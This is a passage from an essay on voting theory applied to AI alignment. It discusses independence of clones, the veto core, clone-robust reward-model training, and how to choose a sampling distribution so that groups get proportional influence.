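Many voting theorists would see the effect of Y′ as a defect. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition called independence of clones, which says that if every voter ranks two candidates next to each other, removing one should not change the result, except that the other may win in its place. The condition rules out vote splitting, in which two similar candidates both lose because they divide their supporters. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule partly because it meets this condition.

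Chooi and colleagues argue against requiring clone-proofness. If 100 samples contain 99 interchangeable neutral summaries and one insult, a clone-proof rule treats the 99 as a single option, so the insult wins if a slim majority favours it. They also consider the condition brittle because it applies only when every voter ranks the clones together.

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, supports the second point in theory but finds that it holds less strongly in practice. One of his measures of how close two candidates are to being clones is the fraction of voters who don't rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, the three best-known clone-proof rules can all fail however small this fraction is, unless it is zero. But in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure skating judges, removing one of two similar candidates changed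 the winner less often the closer they were to being clones, especially under the clone-proof rules.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, three of the five researchers who made the case against clone-proofness, had earlier argued that copies should not matter when developers train a reward model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training on comparisons is sensitive to near-duplicates. In their test, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance received the highest reward at first, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies to the data.

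Their remedy weights each reply by the fraction of all possible replies that are closer to it than to any other reply in the data. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. With this weighting, adding the copies hardly changed the rewards for the three topics. However, the method needs numerical coordinates for the replies and a boundary for the space of possible ones, so it replaces one choice of measure with another.

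The two positions are compatible if copies are informative in some cases but not in others. When a model samples statements, the frequency of an insult is evidence of how unusual it is, and a rule that ignores copies discards this evidence. When copies enter a training set by accident, or because someone is trying to manipulate the result, they are not evidence of what people want. Copies in an occupancy polytope aren't either, since they reflect only how the developer listed the actions. The argument for counting samples from a well-chosen distribution therefore doesn't justify counting policies by volume.

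Philosophers who treat moral theories as voters have met the same difficulty. *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* explains how to adapt the Borda rule so that it measures the size of options instead of counting them. For example, drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it with the left hand at 3pm. Describing an option in finer detail then gives it no extra weight. But it is unclear whether a natural measure of size exists, or whether every candidate would let irrelevant details affect the result.

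### Which distribution, and who chooses it

If the copies are known, a simple fix is to draw the probability of X uniformly between 0 and 1 and divide the rest between Y and Y′ in any way. The veto core then gives X two thirds of the time again. Somebody still has to decide whether Y and Y′ are the same reply, which is easy when they differ only by a synonym but hard when they differ in tone.

Chooi and colleagues suggest two more general sources for D. One is a language model, preferably a base model, since base models seem more politically moderate than models with further training. The other is the population, which their experiments use by drawing a random person and asking a model for a statement from that person's point of view.

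A population-based distribution can lead to majority rule, even though it sounds fair. In the choice between A and B, it makes q equal to w, so A wins whenever more than half the people prefer it. Chooi and colleagues prove a related result for distributions that weight each alternative by its total utility. If clearly more than half the people rank an alternative first and it has over half of the total utility, no other alternative is in the veto core. They see this as a sensible way to take strength of preference into account. For policies, a distribution that draws a random person's favourite would give the 90% camp its preferred reply every time, because that camp could block every other policy.

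Measuring volume over random mixtures of people's favourite policies works better. Each mixture gives every person a random weight, with all ways of dividing the total equally likely, and averages the occupancy measures of their favourite policies using these weights. With 1,000 people, of whom 900 are in the larger camp, the veto core then gives that camp its preferred reply about 91% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on the number of states, copies of replies, or anybody's unit or zero point, but it does depend on the number of people. With ten people, nine of them in the larger camp, it would be 99%.

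This distribution also has weaknesses. When someone has several favourite policies, the choice among them can affect other people. With a large population, nearly all the mixtures are close to the plain average of everyone's favourites, so the veto core requires little more than that no sizeable group does noticeably worse than under that average. The mixtures also never include a compromise that is nobody's favourite, so searching for policies that are better for some people and worse for none requires a separate step. Still, for a developer who wants proportional influence and can't settle on a zero point, this distribution seems more defensible than uniform volume.

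Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. Voting on the distribution would be awkward, because each camp can work out which one favours it. If the developer chooses alone, it takes some of the influence that the veto core was meant to divide among the groups. It would be better for a representative panel to agree on a method, such as random mixtures of favourites, before anyone knows how large the camps are on a particular issue.
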